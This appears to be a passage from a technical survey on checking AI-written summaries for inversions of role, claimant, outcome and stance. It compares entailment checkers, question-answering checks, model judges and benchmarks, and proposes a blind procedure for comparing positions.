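A summary can also repeat a claim without saying who made it. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini list what 30 short texts state or imply, and asked people to judge the lists. One text reads, "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing." The output listed "girl steals" as a fact, which people marked as wrong. In another text, Robin knows that Kai wants her to like an outfit and says that she loves it. The output listed as a fact that Robin loves the outfit, although the text reports only what she said.

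An entailment model the researchers used for comparison classified both mistakes as entailed by the source. It did the same with the claim that a man experienced cold weather on a trip, though in the source he only anticipated it. In each case, the words of the false statement appear in the source, but as part of somebody's accusation, remark or expectation.

De Santis and colleagues represent such sentences by placing one statement inside another. Their instructions turn "Sue denied she ate the cake" into (Sue, denies, (Sue, eats, cake)). Halden's denial would become:

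> (Halden, denies, (Halden, owes, deposits))

A program that extracted the inner statement and treated it as fact would report that Halden owes deposits, which is the opposite of what Halden claimed. "Mary regrets that she didn't marry John" implies that she didn't marry him. But "said", "believed" and "accused" don't establish whether the inner statement is true, so a checker has to consider the outer verb before using the inner statement.

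In early trials, several models were only about 65 percent accurate when asked whether a statement was asserted as true. The researchers therefore decided never to accept an inner statement as a fact by itself, and a reviewer can follow the same rule. The study covered only 30 short texts and two older models, so it illustrates the error but cannot show how common it is. Ramnath and colleagues give a better idea of its frequency, since they found viewpoint distortions in about a fifth of dialogue summaries.

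### Whole articles and whole debates

*P^3SUM* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) had already measured lost positions, but much more crudely, with a classifier that labels a text as politically left, center or right. The study applied it to 500 news articles and to summaries by six systems, including ChatGPT. The label changed in more than half of the summaries. Such systems still scored high on an automatic test of factual accuracy, from 0.84 to 0.94 out of 1.

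The researchers' own summarizer, P3Sum, is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and refines the whole summary over 1,000 steps. At each step, a classifier steers the draft toward the article's political label. On three news datasets, 54 to 55 percent of P3Sum's summaries kept the article's label, compared with 49 to 54 percent for the best competing system on each. The same classifier also graded the summaries, which should have given P3Sum an advantage.

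The claim that more than half of summaries change position is uncertain because the classifier behind it judges the slant of a whole text and doesn't identify who holds a position or what it is about. It labeled the summary "Biden must confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change" as right-leaning, which few readers would. Its label also changed for 57 to 61 percent of the human-written reference summaries. In one collection, where each reference is a single sentence, 38 percent supposedly moved all the way from left to right. This looks more like a weakness of the classifier on short texts than a habit of human writers.

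Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, use specific targets instead. They take each provision of a resolution in the European Parliament and have a language model mark which statements in the debate support or attack it. They do the same for a summary of the debate and compare the results. Every provision starts with a strength of 0.5. If the supporting arguments have a combined weight *S* and the attacking arguments a combined weight *A*, then:

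> strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (S − A)

Each argument starts with a weight of 0.2, and *n* arguments that do not affect one another combine to 1 − 0.8ⁿ. With three supporting and three attacking arguments, *S* and *A* are both 0.488 and the strength is 0.5. If a summary leaves out two of the attacks, *A* falls to 0.2 and the strength rises to 0.64. The provision then looks popular, even though the summary has not misreported any speaker.

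In a debate about the internal market, a provision on continuing a program called Better Regulation had a strength of 0.47. Its strength was 0.54 in a summary by Claude Sonnet, which kept five supporting and six attacking arguments, and 0.89 in a summary by the smaller Claude Haiku, which kept three supporting arguments and one attacking argument. Across four summaries of two debates, the share of provisions that stayed on the same side of 0.5 ranged from 0.19 to 0.53, but the summaries' BERTScores, which compare the meanings of words, were all between 0.82 and 0.84.

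The cutoff at 0.5 exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the small move from 0.47 to 0.54 counts as a change of side. The links between arguments and provisions are also rough. The model that marked them was 68 percent accurate in a separate test, and it counted a general remark about investing in education and research as support for Better Regulation. Leaving out opponents is an omission, but it becomes an inversion when the summary draws a false conclusion from what is left, such as "Members broadly supported the program".

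### Searching by stance

A checker working with a long source has to find the passages where a person takes a position. Many search tools use embeddings for this, which match the subject well but often fail to distinguish which side a passage is on. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested three embedding models on requests such as "Find arguments supporting" followed by a claim. With the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7 percent of the results were on the right subject but took the wrong side. Removing the stance word from the request barely changed the similarity scores.

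They then trained the models to place arguments for the requested side closer to the request than arguments for the other side. On held-out examples, this reduced Qwen's wrong-side results to 2 percent. But the models now gave too much weight to words like "supporting" and too little to the subject, which the researchers call "topical collapse". On another test set, the share of Qwen's results that took the requested side but on the wrong subject rose from 5.6 to 12.9 percent.

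As a remedy, the researchers varied the wrong answers used to train the embedding model. Some were on the wrong subject. Others were reversals, in which a language model kept an argument's facts and most of its wording but removed the link between those facts and the claim. An argument and its reversal shared about 59 percent of their words, compared with 9 percent for ordinary opposing arguments, so the embedding model had fewer accidental differences to rely on.

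On a fresh set of arguments, 84.5 percent of the retrained Qwen model's results were right about both subject and side. Results on the wrong subject fell to 7.8 percent, from 11.7 percent after the original training. The two smaller models did not benefit in the same way. BGE-Large returned fewer arguments on the wrong subject, but the share on the wrong side nearly doubled, to 23.2 percent.

A search tool of this kind could help a reviewer find arguments for and against a rent cap. It would not show who holds each view, because its training covers arguments and claims but not speakers. The researchers also did not test whether it can distinguish a faithful summary from an inverted one. With an ordinary embedding search, retrieving everything on the subject and sorting it by side afterward is safer.

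### A blind comparison

The safest way to check a position is to extract it separately from the source and the summary, then compare the two results. Someone who has just read in the summary that Ruiz backed the cap may look for support in the source and find it. In the older dataset that Min and colleagues rechecked, seeing a model's proposed labels seems to have misled annotators in much the same way. The procedure below therefore gives the source and the summary to different readers, neither of whom sees the other text.

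1. List the positions that the summary reports. Write each target as a full proposal, such as "There should be a rent cap", and avoid words like "ban", "abandon" and "not" where possible.
2. Give one checker the source without the summary. Ask who takes a position on the proposal, whether each of them is for it, against it or mixed, and which words show this. "Not stated" must be an allowed answer.
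3. Give a different person, or a fresh session of a model, the summary without the source, and ask the same questions.
4. If a position appears only in someone else's account, record that person as well. "Halden said Ruiz had backed the cap" is evidence of what Halden said, and not of what Ruiz thought.
5. Compare the holder, the target and the direction. Note any difference in intensity separately.

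The question in the second step must not reveal the summary's answer. "Did Ruiz back the rent cap?" invites a yes, while "Who took a position on whether there should be a rent cap?" does not. For the court story, the source checker should answer that Ruiz was against it and quote "had opposed the rent cap". Different summaries would then give these results:

| Wording in the summary | Answer from the summary | Result |
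|---|---|---|
| "Ruiz, a critic of the rent cap" | Ruiz: against | Match |
| "Ruiz, who had backed the rent cap" | Ruiz: for | Stance inversion |
| "Ruiz, who had opposed scrapping the rent cap" | Ruiz: for | Stance inversion |
| "The union, which had opposed the rent cap" | The union: against | Claimant swap |
| "Ruiz, who had fiercely opposed the rent cap" | Ruiz: against | Match, but exaggerated |

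Asking only which side the speaker takes avoids the five-point scale, on which GPT-5.4 often exaggerated. Models also tend to shift neutral positions to one side, so a person should read the passage whenever one answer is "mixed" and the other is not.

Separate readings can still miss an inversion if a model misreads "backed" in the summary as opposition, because its answer will then match the source. A person can catch this by comparing the quoted words, in this case "had opposed the rent cap" and "had backed the rent cap". If either quotation contains a negation or a verb such as "denied", the comparison is worth making even when the answers agree. None of the studies above tested the whole procedure, so anyone adopting it should first try it on known errors. The source answers can be reused, so checking another summary of the same document takes only one new reading unless that summary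 mentions a new target.

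## Testing each statement by entailment and with model judges

A blind comparison of positions covers only one kind of claim. An entailment check tests whether each statement in a summary follows from the source, whether the statement describes a lawsuit, a denial, a ruling or an opinion. How well it catches inversions depends on whether the underlying model distinguishes who did what or relies mostly on word overlap.

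### From a summary to a verdict

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise (here a passage from the source) and a hypothesis (the statement to test). It assigns a probability to each of three labels: entailment, contradiction, and neutral, which means that the premise leaves the question open. A checker built around such a model works in four steps:

1. Split the summary into single claims.
2. Retrieve the source passages that bear on each claim.
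3. Test each claim against its passages.
4. Combine the results into a verdict on the summary.

A claim should pass only if the source entails it. A checker that also accepted neutral claims would miss the role inversion, because the court story does not strictly contradict it.

An entailment model's accuracy depends heavily on how much text it compares at once. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) tested a model trained on MNLI, whose examples are mostly single sentences. Its balanced accuracy on news summaries was 56.4 percent when it compared whole articles with whole summaries and 70.3 percent when it compared sentences. Using two neighboring source sentences at a time raised accuracy slightly, to 71.2 percent. A second sentence can supply the name that a pronoun such as "it" refers to.

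Their example of the fourth step is a table comparing four source sentences with three summary sentences. Each cell is the probability that the source sentence entails the summary sentence.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
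| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the bottom row, so the summary scores (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without its unsupported third sentence, it would score 0.985. As with SRLScore, a single unsupported sentence lowers the average less in a longer summary.

Taking the lowest score instead would expose the bad sentence, but on Laban and colleagues' benchmark it lowered balanced accuracy from 72.1 to 68.8 percent. A reviewer can also leave the scores uncombined and list the claims from lowest score to highest, each beside the source sentence that came closest to supporting it.

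### What splitting can lose

SummaC splits a summary into sentences, but some sentences need to be split further. The sentence about Councillor Ruiz does, as it did for labeling, because it contains both true and false claims and a model may give them a single middling score.

Careless splitting can also remove the words that determine whether a claim is true. These invented sentences show how:

| Summary sentence | Claim after splitting | What disappeared |
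|---|---|---|
| "Ruiz said that the court had not accepted the denial." | "The court did not accept the denial." | The speaker |
| "The court did not accept the denial or dismiss the case." | "The court dismissed the case." | The negation |
| "Halden denied owing any deposits." | "Halden owed deposits." | The denial |

The claim about the court passes because the story supports it, although the story never reports that Ruiz said so. The other two claims are the opposite of what the summary said. They will usually cause false alarms, but if the original sentence contradicts the source, they could match the source.

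Each claim should therefore keep its speaker, its "not" and any verb such as "denied". A quick safeguard is to test whether the summary sentence entails each claim split from it. This should catch a lost negation, but it is less reliable for a lost speaker, because entailment models sometimes treat an accusation or a remark as a fact.

### The word-overlap shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that entailment models were answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. MNLI rewards this shortcut. In its training data, they counted 2,158 examples where it gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis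 drops a negation, without using word order.

Their test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets this shortcut and two narrower versions of it.

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Every word appears in the premise | "The doctors visited the lawyer." | "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
| The words appear next to each other in the premise | "The senator near the lawyer danced." | "The lawyer danced." |
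| The words form a complete phrase or clause in the premise | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." | "The actor slept." |

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it works and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates. They chose nouns and verbs that remain plausible when the subject and object are swapped, so plausibility doesn't indicate the correct label. They merged "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single label because people could reasonably disagree about which applies to a swap.

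The four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, got almost all the entailed pairs right. On the non-entailed pairs, they mostly scored below 10 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. BERT scored 84 percent on MNLI's test set but 0 percent on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

People also make mistakes on HANS. Ninety-five crowd workers averaged 76 percent accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97 percent. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they were not using the models' shortcut.

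Here is what the shortcut, applied strictly, does with the court story when the whole story is the premise:

| Sentence | Correct answer | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Role: "Halden Properties sued the tenants' union." | Reject | Accept |
| Claimant: "The union denied owing any deposits." | Reject | Accept |
| Outcome: "The court accepted the denial." | Reject | Reject, because "accepted" is new |
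| Stance: "Councillor Ruiz, who had backed the rent cap, criticised the ruling." | Reject | Reject, because "backed" is new |
| Control: "Halden Properties was sued by the tenants' union." | Accept | Reject, because "was" and "by" are new |

It gets two of five right, both for a bad reason. The shortcut about "not" has a similar problem. It would catch the outcome inversion, where the negation is missing, but it would also flag "The court rejected the denial", where the verb expresses the negation and the meaning is unchanged.

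McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the model, since BERT does well on grammatical tests that require telling subjects from objects. To check, they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8 percent of its original size, and most of the retrained models then did very well on HANS. But when they left valid passives out of the added pairs, BERT scored 0 percent on those passives, probably because it had learned from the remaining examples that a passive premise never entails anything. If a source used the control sentence, such a model would reject the correct summary "The tenants' union sued Halden Properties".

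### HANS and larger models

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50 percent on HANS.

| Model | Year of study | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard training | 2025 | 52% |
| BERT, standard training | 2026 | 52.4% |
| BERT, best method for removing shortcuts | 2026 | 65.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2026 | 52.3% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2024 | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 82% |

The 2025 BERT result and both OpenAI results come from Min and colleagues, who took the ChatGPT-3.5 score from an earlier study. The other two BERT rows come from *UNMASK* (2026), which also reports that standard BERT rejected only 9.5 percent of the invalid pairs designed to test the broadest shortcut. The best repair raised this to 55.5 percent, but with wide variation among three training runs. The Gemma score is from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), whose prompts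 included worked examples.

A small model released in 2025 did no better than BERT, so being recent is evidently not enough, but size and prompting both help. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested base versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 to 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models. On HANS and most other entailment tests, the models did poorly without examples in the prompt, improved sharply with one, and gained little after three or four. Larger models also did better.

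GPT-4o's 82 percent covers all 30 templates, so its accuracy on subject and object swaps alone could be higher or lower. Leading models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o and probably do better on pairs this short, but one correct answer is still weak evidence that the next will be correct. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) took existing entailment problems and replaced a word shared by the premise and hypothesis, such as "girl", in both sentences, which leaves the reasoning unchanged. Models did about as well on individual variants as on the originals, but much worse when they had to get most variants of the same problem right. Replacing verbs caused the most trouble. A checker that rejects a swap with "sued" may therefore accept the same swap with "evicted".

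### Checkers built for summaries

Ordinary entailment models did badly on summaries at first. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on MNLI and measured a balanced accuracy of 51.5 percent, barely above guessing. Their alternative, FactCC, is the same BERT model trained on about a million news sentences, roughly half of which they corrupted using rules that swap names, numbers or pronouns, or add or remove "not". FactCC scored 74.2 percent on 503 sentences from real summarizers.

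A version of FactCC that highlights suspicious words flagged a summary sentence that confused a speaker with the person she was speaking about. In the news story, the publicist Angela Moore said that the musician B.B. King was back home resting, but the summarizer wrote that Moore was resting at home. Crowd workers who were given such highlights finished their checks 21 percent faster and agreed with one another somewhat more.

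FactCC's rules cover some inversions better than others. Removing "not" creates an outcome inversion, and replacing a name can create a claimant swap. But FactCC replaces only one name at a time, so it never turns "The tenants' union sued Halden Properties" into "Halden Properties sued the tenants' union". It also has no rule that changes "opposed" to "backed". Its random swaps can be easy to spot, whereas a model's own inversions tend to be plausible. One training example attributes a quotation from the football coach Guy Luzon to "coach Bordeaux".

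FactCC also did not transfer well to other data. In tests by Laban and colleagues, it scored 75.9 percent on its own test data and 59.4 percent on the FRANK summaries.

SummaC kept the entailment model unchanged but changed the size of the texts it compares. Across six datasets, its better version scored 74.4 percent, compared with 62.8 for FactCC and 61.3 for an entailment model applied to whole documents. This version uses all the scores in a column of the table, not just the highest, because one high score may be a mistake. Swaps make this a real risk, because the role inversion can pass if just one source sentence seems to support it, and the sentence about the lawsuit contains exactly the same words. SummaC does nothing else to correct the word-overlap shortcut, so it is only as sensitive to word order as the entailment model it uses.

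#### Asking questions of both texts

Question-answering checks work differently. A program generates questions, answers each one from the source and from the summary, and compares the answers. Everything depends on the questions. Suppose a summary opens with "Halden Properties sued the tenants' union" and is otherwise correct:

| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the summary | Result |
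|---|---|---|---|
| "Who sued?" | The tenants' union | Halden Properties | Mismatch |
| "What was the dispute about?" | Deposits | Deposits | Match |

The question "Who sued?" exposes the role inversion because its answer is one of the swapped parties. If a program generated ten questions about only the subject, the amounts and the date, the summary would pass all of them.

A question can also contain the error it should test. FEQA, an early checker of this type, generates its questions from the summary. From the faulty sentence it could produce "Whom did Halden Properties sue?", and a model reading the source might answer "the tenants' union", the only other party to the lawsuit. That answer would match the summary, so the check would miss the error. "What did the court accept?" has the same flaw, because a careless reader of "did not accept the denial" will answer "the denial". As in the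 blind comparison of positions, the questions should leave the doubtful part open and allow "not stated" as an answer.

QuestEval generates questions from both the source and the summary, so it can also detect when the summary leaves something out. In Laban and colleagues' comparison, QuestEval scored 69.4 percent and FEQA scored 58.7 percent. Both processed 20 to 40 documents a minute, compared with about 430 for SummaC.

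#### Better training errors

Like FactCC, *MiniCheck* (2024) trained a checker on planted errors, but it used GPT-4 to create them. The errors were meant to be realistic, and the examples were meant to require checking every fact in a claim and combining information from several source sentences. This training should prepare a checker to detect inversions better than random name swaps do, since it must reject a claim with one wrong relation among several correct ones. The resulting checker, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of fact-checking datasets at one four-hundredth of the cost.

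*Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later 7-billion-parameter version scored 84.6 percent on the FRANK summaries, while Qwen2.5-72B, a general model about ten times larger, scored 87.5 percent. Both scores cover every category of error in FRANK, not just inversions.

### Prompting a model judge

A general language model can decide whether a summary sentence is faithful to the document, name any error and explain its decision, all in one prompt. Alfano and colleagues give the model the document, one sentence of the summary and definitions of several kinds of error. They adapted an earlier method in which the model saw the entire summary at once, and found that judging one sentence at a time worked better.

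They also trained small judges on planted errors. In one method, they damaged the sentences of a good summary. In the other, they damaged the document and then summarized the damaged version normally, which makes the false summary as smooth as a true one. Their best judges were trained with the second method. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on FRANK from 75.0 to 86.0 percent, although the stronger Gemma 2 9B gained little more than a point.

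Asking a model judge to reason in writing probably helps it check roles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered most of the implausible roles in CenterBench once it could reason in writing, and Min and colleagues cite two studies in which written explanations improved entailment judgments. Someone still needs to read the explanation, since a judge can describe an error and pass the summary anyway, as one did in the LongNovel tests.

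#### Judges with opinions of their own

A judge can fail because it relies on its own knowledge over the source. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges that grade answers against a supplied reference answer. When the researchers replaced the reference with a different answer, accuracy dropped substantially for every judge. The drop was especially large when the candidate answer matched the new reference, because judges often rejected it anyway. Absurd replacements caused larger drops than plausible ones, which suggests that the judges' own knowledge interfered with their grading.

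A faithfulness check needs the opposite. If a document reports that an unlikely party won, a model judge may prefer the summary in which the expected party wins. The prompt should therefore say to follow the source even where it contradicts the model's prior knowledge. The model may not follow this instruction, but using names it has never encountered, as in the court story, at least ensures that it has no specific knowledge about the parties.

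Length and order can also sway a judge, according to earlier work cited in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own data, from October 2026, offer a rough test of whether a judge favors text from its own model family. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 80 percent on answers by the company's older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 78 percent on answers by Llama 2 and 81 percent on answers by Mistral 7B. These figures show no obvious favoritism, but balanced accuracy could stay the same if a judge raised fewer false alarms and missed more errors, and GPT-6 Sol might still favor text it wrote itself.

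A judge from Perplexity did show a large difference, scoring 85 percent on the Llama and Mistral answers but only 54 percent on the GPT answers. The lower score may be due to more polished writing, or to the stronger models making fewer and subtler errors. The study did not vary the fluency or confidence of a text while keeping its errors the same, so the scores can't separate the two explanations.

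### Six judges in October 2026

Liu and colleagues tested whether cheap "decision models" can replace a general model as judge. A decision model chooses among fixed verdicts and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. The study compared five of them with GPT-6 Sol on 9,852 items covering five kinds of error, including invented facts and ignored instructions.

The other three tasks, which are closer to inversions, were to find wrong entities or relations, claims that a supplied source contradicts or doesn't support, and contradictions within a text. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, with the dataset in brackets.

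| Judge | Wrong entity or relation (FAVABench) | Wrong entity or relation (HADTest) | Unsupported by source (RAGTruth) | Self-contradiction (ContraDoc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 67.3 | 80.4 | 82.7 | 77.7 |
| Perplexity's pplx | 65.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 | 75.0 |
| TypeSafe AI's jev | 66.6 | 75.0 | 82.5 | 68.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.6 | 73.0 | 64.0 | 68.2 |
| Liquid AI's d1 | 58.4 | 72.8 | 75.8 | 58.9 |
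| Cloudflare's clef | 62.7 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 62.9 |

The judges had no source to consult in the entity and relation task, so they had to rely on what they knew about the world. That knowledge would be useless for detecting a role inversion in the example of Halden and the union. All six judges did better on HADTest, which contains errors that GPT-4o inserted, than on FAVABench, which contains errors that models made naturally.

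In the paper, GPT-6 Sol scores 81.6 percent on this task when the two datasets are combined, higher than on either dataset alone. Most of the FAVABench answers contain such an error, but only a tenth of the HADTest answers do, so a judge gains in the combined score just by flagging more of FAVABench than of HADTest, much as FactGraph could gain by recognizing XSum.

RAGTruth comes closest to checking a summary, because the judges have the source. GPT-6 Sol and pplx have the same score there but make different errors. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9 percent of the faulty answers and flagged 28.8 percent of the sound ones, while pplx missed 31.5 percent and flagged 3.2 percent. With 10 faulty answers in 100, GPT-6 Sol would catch about nine and raise 26 false alarms, and pplx would catch about seven and raise three. If a person checks every flag and missing an inversion has serious consequences, GPT-6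 Sol is the better choice. It also had higher balanced accuracy on the 900 summaries in this dataset, 82 percent against 72 for pplx.

Isolated errors were harder to find. When answers had three or more marked errors, pplx caught 96 percent of them, but it caught only 57 percent of answers with one error. GPT-6 Sol caught 91 percent of those single-error answers. A summary whose only mistake is a swapped pair of names would also be a single-error answer.

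The ContraDoc results suggest which inversions are hardest to detect. Each document contradicts itself because a false sentence was either inserted or substituted for a true one. GPT-6 Sol caught 93 percent of the insertions but only 53 percent of the replacements, and pplx caught 91 and 32 percent. An inversion in a summary is usually a replacement, so the correct sentence is no longer there to contradict it. GPT-6 Sol also caught 90 percent of contradictions involving negations or numbers, but only 40 percent of those involving a perspective or emotion. This gap suggests that judges may miss stance inversions, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because the two groups had only 63 and 58 documents and the judges had no separate source to check against.

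A model's confidence is a weak guide to which of its verdicts need checking. GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90 percent confidence in 88 percent of its decisions, and those decisions included 69 percent of its errors. The confidence of pplx was somewhat more useful. Sending jev the fifth of the RAGTruth answers that pplx was least sure about raised balanced accuracy from 82.7 to 84.6 percent, at little more than 1 percent of GPT-6 Sol's cost. But GPT-6 Sol gave only a verdict and its confidence, so the comparison does not show how well it could do if it wrote out its reasoning.

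### Which inversions to leave to other checks

Entailment checks work best on outcome inversions, because the source usually states the decision in one sentence and the false claim contradicts it. Even shallow models can detect a missing "not". Reviewers can expect some false alarms about accurate rewordings such as "rejected".

For role inversions, the choice of model matters more than the method. A small entailment model may accept a swap because the words match, so its acceptance is weak evidence when either party named in the summary could have done the act. Those sentences also need a role check, which can be as simple as asking "Who sued whom?" of the source and the summary separately. A large model judge can do more of this checking, provided it is given the relevant source passage.

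Whether an entailment test can catch a claimant swap depends on how the text is split into claims and how pronouns are resolved. If each claim keeps its speaker and every pronoun is replaced with the right name, a swapped claim such as "The union denied owing any deposits" can be tested like any other unsupported claim. If splitting has removed the speaker, no entailment model can detect the error, and the reviewer has to compare attributions directly.

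Stance inversions should be checked with the blind comparison of holder, target and direction. An entailment test may well catch a plain reversal, such as "backed" in place of "opposed", but positions often depend on a whole passage.

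## Testing a detector before trusting it

A detector (any program or model used to flag errors) can have a high published score and still miss every inversion. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 faulty summaries, 90 with invented facts and 10 with swapped parties. A detector that caught every invention and no swaps would flag 90 percent of them. Anyone who needs a detector to catch inversions has to test it on material where missing them would clearly lower its score.

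### Pairs and controls

Such a test is built from minimal pairs, each made up of two texts that differ only in the feature under test. The court story gives one pair, in which the texts differ only in who sued. Adding a passive version of each sentence makes the test much harder to pass by accident.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Active | "The tenants' union sued Halden Properties." | "Halden Properties sued the tenants' union." |
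| Passive | "Halden Properties was sued by the tenants' union." | "The tenants' union was sued by Halden Properties." |

A detector that flags everything, passes everything, or flags any change in the order of the names gets only two of the four cases right. The true passive is again the control.

Scoring whole pairs is stricter than scoring each sentence separately. A pair counts as correct only if the detector passes the true sentence and flags the false one, so random guessing scores 25 percent instead of 50. If a detector is right 90 percent of the time on each kind of sentence, and its mistakes on the two kinds are independent, it gets 81 percent of pairs right.

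A useful benchmark also labels each error by type and includes both planted and natural errors. With planted errors, testers know the right answer and can make as many pairs as they need, but these errors may not resemble the ones models make. Natural errors are realistic but rare. The two kinds need separate scores because detectors often do better on planted errors, as all six judges did in the October 2026 comparison of decision models.

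### Scores by error type

InFi-Check-FG, the test set from *InFi-Check*, is one of the few benchmarks that report scores by error type. To build it, the researchers had language models summarize BBC news stories and Wikipedia articles of 300 to 1,000 words. Three models voted on whether the article supported each summary sentence, and a model rewrote any sentence that failed. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet then planted errors in nine ways, which the researchers grouped using the FRANK categories.

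| Category | Ways of planting the error | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Change the relation; turn a prediction into a fact | 85 |
| Entity | Substitute another entity from the article; shorten a precise phrase until it is wrong | 21 |
| Circumstance | Substitute another time, place or similar detail | 29 |
| Coreference | Swap pronouns; merge two sentences under one subject | 64 |
| Discourse link | Reverse the order of events, or cause and effect | 30 |
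| Out-of-article | Add a detail the article does not contain | 38 |
| No error | None | 252 |

In one example of merging, a newspaper reported some charges and a district attorney did not return requests for comment, but in the merged sentence it is the newspaper that did not return them. This is a true inversion. However, the entity category also covers shortening "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue", which is not an inversion, and no category is reserved for stance. The scores by type are therefore only a rough guide to inversions.

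The paper describes all 519 samples as manually verified. According to its appendix, however, GPT-4.1 screened the full set and people checked only 140. They found two wrong labels, both among the 20 summaries they checked that were labeled error-free. If that rate held for all 252 summaries with that label, some of the false alarms in the results would be correct detections.

The table gives the percentage of samples in which a detector named the right category. InFi-Checker is the researchers' own detector, and the version tested here is built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Balanced accuracy is the average over all seven rows of the previous table, so random guessing would score about 14 percent.

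| | GPT-5, no examples | GPT-4o, one example | InFi-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 63.5 | 84.7 | 95.3 |
| Entity | 57.1 | 61.9 | 90.5 |
| Coreference | 42.2 | 75.0 | 95.3 |
| Discourse link | 16.7 | 0.0 | 86.7 |
| No error | 41.3 | 91.7 | 89.3 |
| Balanced accuracy | 49.1 | 64.7 | 90.9 |

Some of these samples are very small. GPT-5's 57 percent on entity errors is 12 correct answers out of 21. The o3 model got the same score in another test, and the paper's 95 percent confidence interval for that score runs from 37 to 76 percent.

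#### The wrong name for a real error

A detector that notices an error but puts it in the wrong category gets no credit in these scores. For a reviewer, though, any flag on a faulty summary is useful. The paper's breakdown of wrong answers lets us count both correctly categorized errors and flags of any kind. The next table does this for three general models, each given one example, and for InFi-Checker. A few answers are missing from the breakdown and are counted as misses.

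| Detector | Entity (21): right type, any flag | Coreference (64): right type, any flag | Discourse link (30): right type, any flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13, 17 | 48, 59 | 0, 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15, 17 | 10, 50 | 4, 14 |
| o3 | 12, 15 | 36, 57 | 1, 17 |
| InFi-Checker | 19, 20 | 61, 64 | 26, 29 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 50 of the 64 coreference errors but called 38 of them entity errors, so it appears to miss most of them if it must also name the error type. "Entity error" is a reasonable label for a sentence that credits an act to the wrong person. However, the general models passed many discourse link errors as correct, so swapped causes and effects remain a real weakness. When any flag counts as a detection, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy across all error types rises to 90.0 percent, against 93.7 for InFi-Checker, and the gap between them shrinks from 26 points to less than four.

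#### Errors from the same source

InFi-Checker was trained on 15,660 samples made by the same pipeline as the test set, but from different documents, so it could have learned how GPT-4o and Claude tend to write errors. To check this, the researchers made another test set with the same nine methods but used DeepSeek-V3.2 to plant all the errors. InFi-Checker's balanced accuracy fell from 90.9 to 80.7 percent, still far above the best general model's 45.3 percent. Its coreference score stayed high at 89 percent, but its entity score fell from 90 to 38 percent.

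The natural errors in FRANK are a harder test. When detectors were scored only on whether they identified an error, InFi-Checker reached 77.2 percent balanced accuracy and GPT-5 reached 76.5. When they were scored on naming the right category, InFi-Checker's coreference score was 21 percent, compared with 95 percent on its own benchmark of planted errors. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because many FRANK summaries contain several errors and a detector tends to name only one. Even so, a high score on planted errors does not guarantee a similar score on natural ones.

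### Two benchmarks of natural errors

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten older datasets into a test of about 13,000 items, each with a document, a claim, and a human judgment of whether the document supports the claim. The claims come from news and dialogue summaries, answers by chatbots and search engines, and Wikipedia, and nobody planted errors in them. The benchmark has no scores by error type, and it does not separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones because contradictions are rare in it. Outcome inversions normally contradict their source, so the benchmark probably contains few of them.

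In 2024, GPT-4 averaged 75.3 percent balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, but its scores ranged from 59 percent on one dataset to 88 percent on another. *FaithLens* (2025) reports that Seo and colleagues examined LLM-AggreFact and another dataset, HoVer, and judged 9.1 percent of the examples ambiguous and 6.6 percent mislabeled. Many newer papers use a cleaned version.

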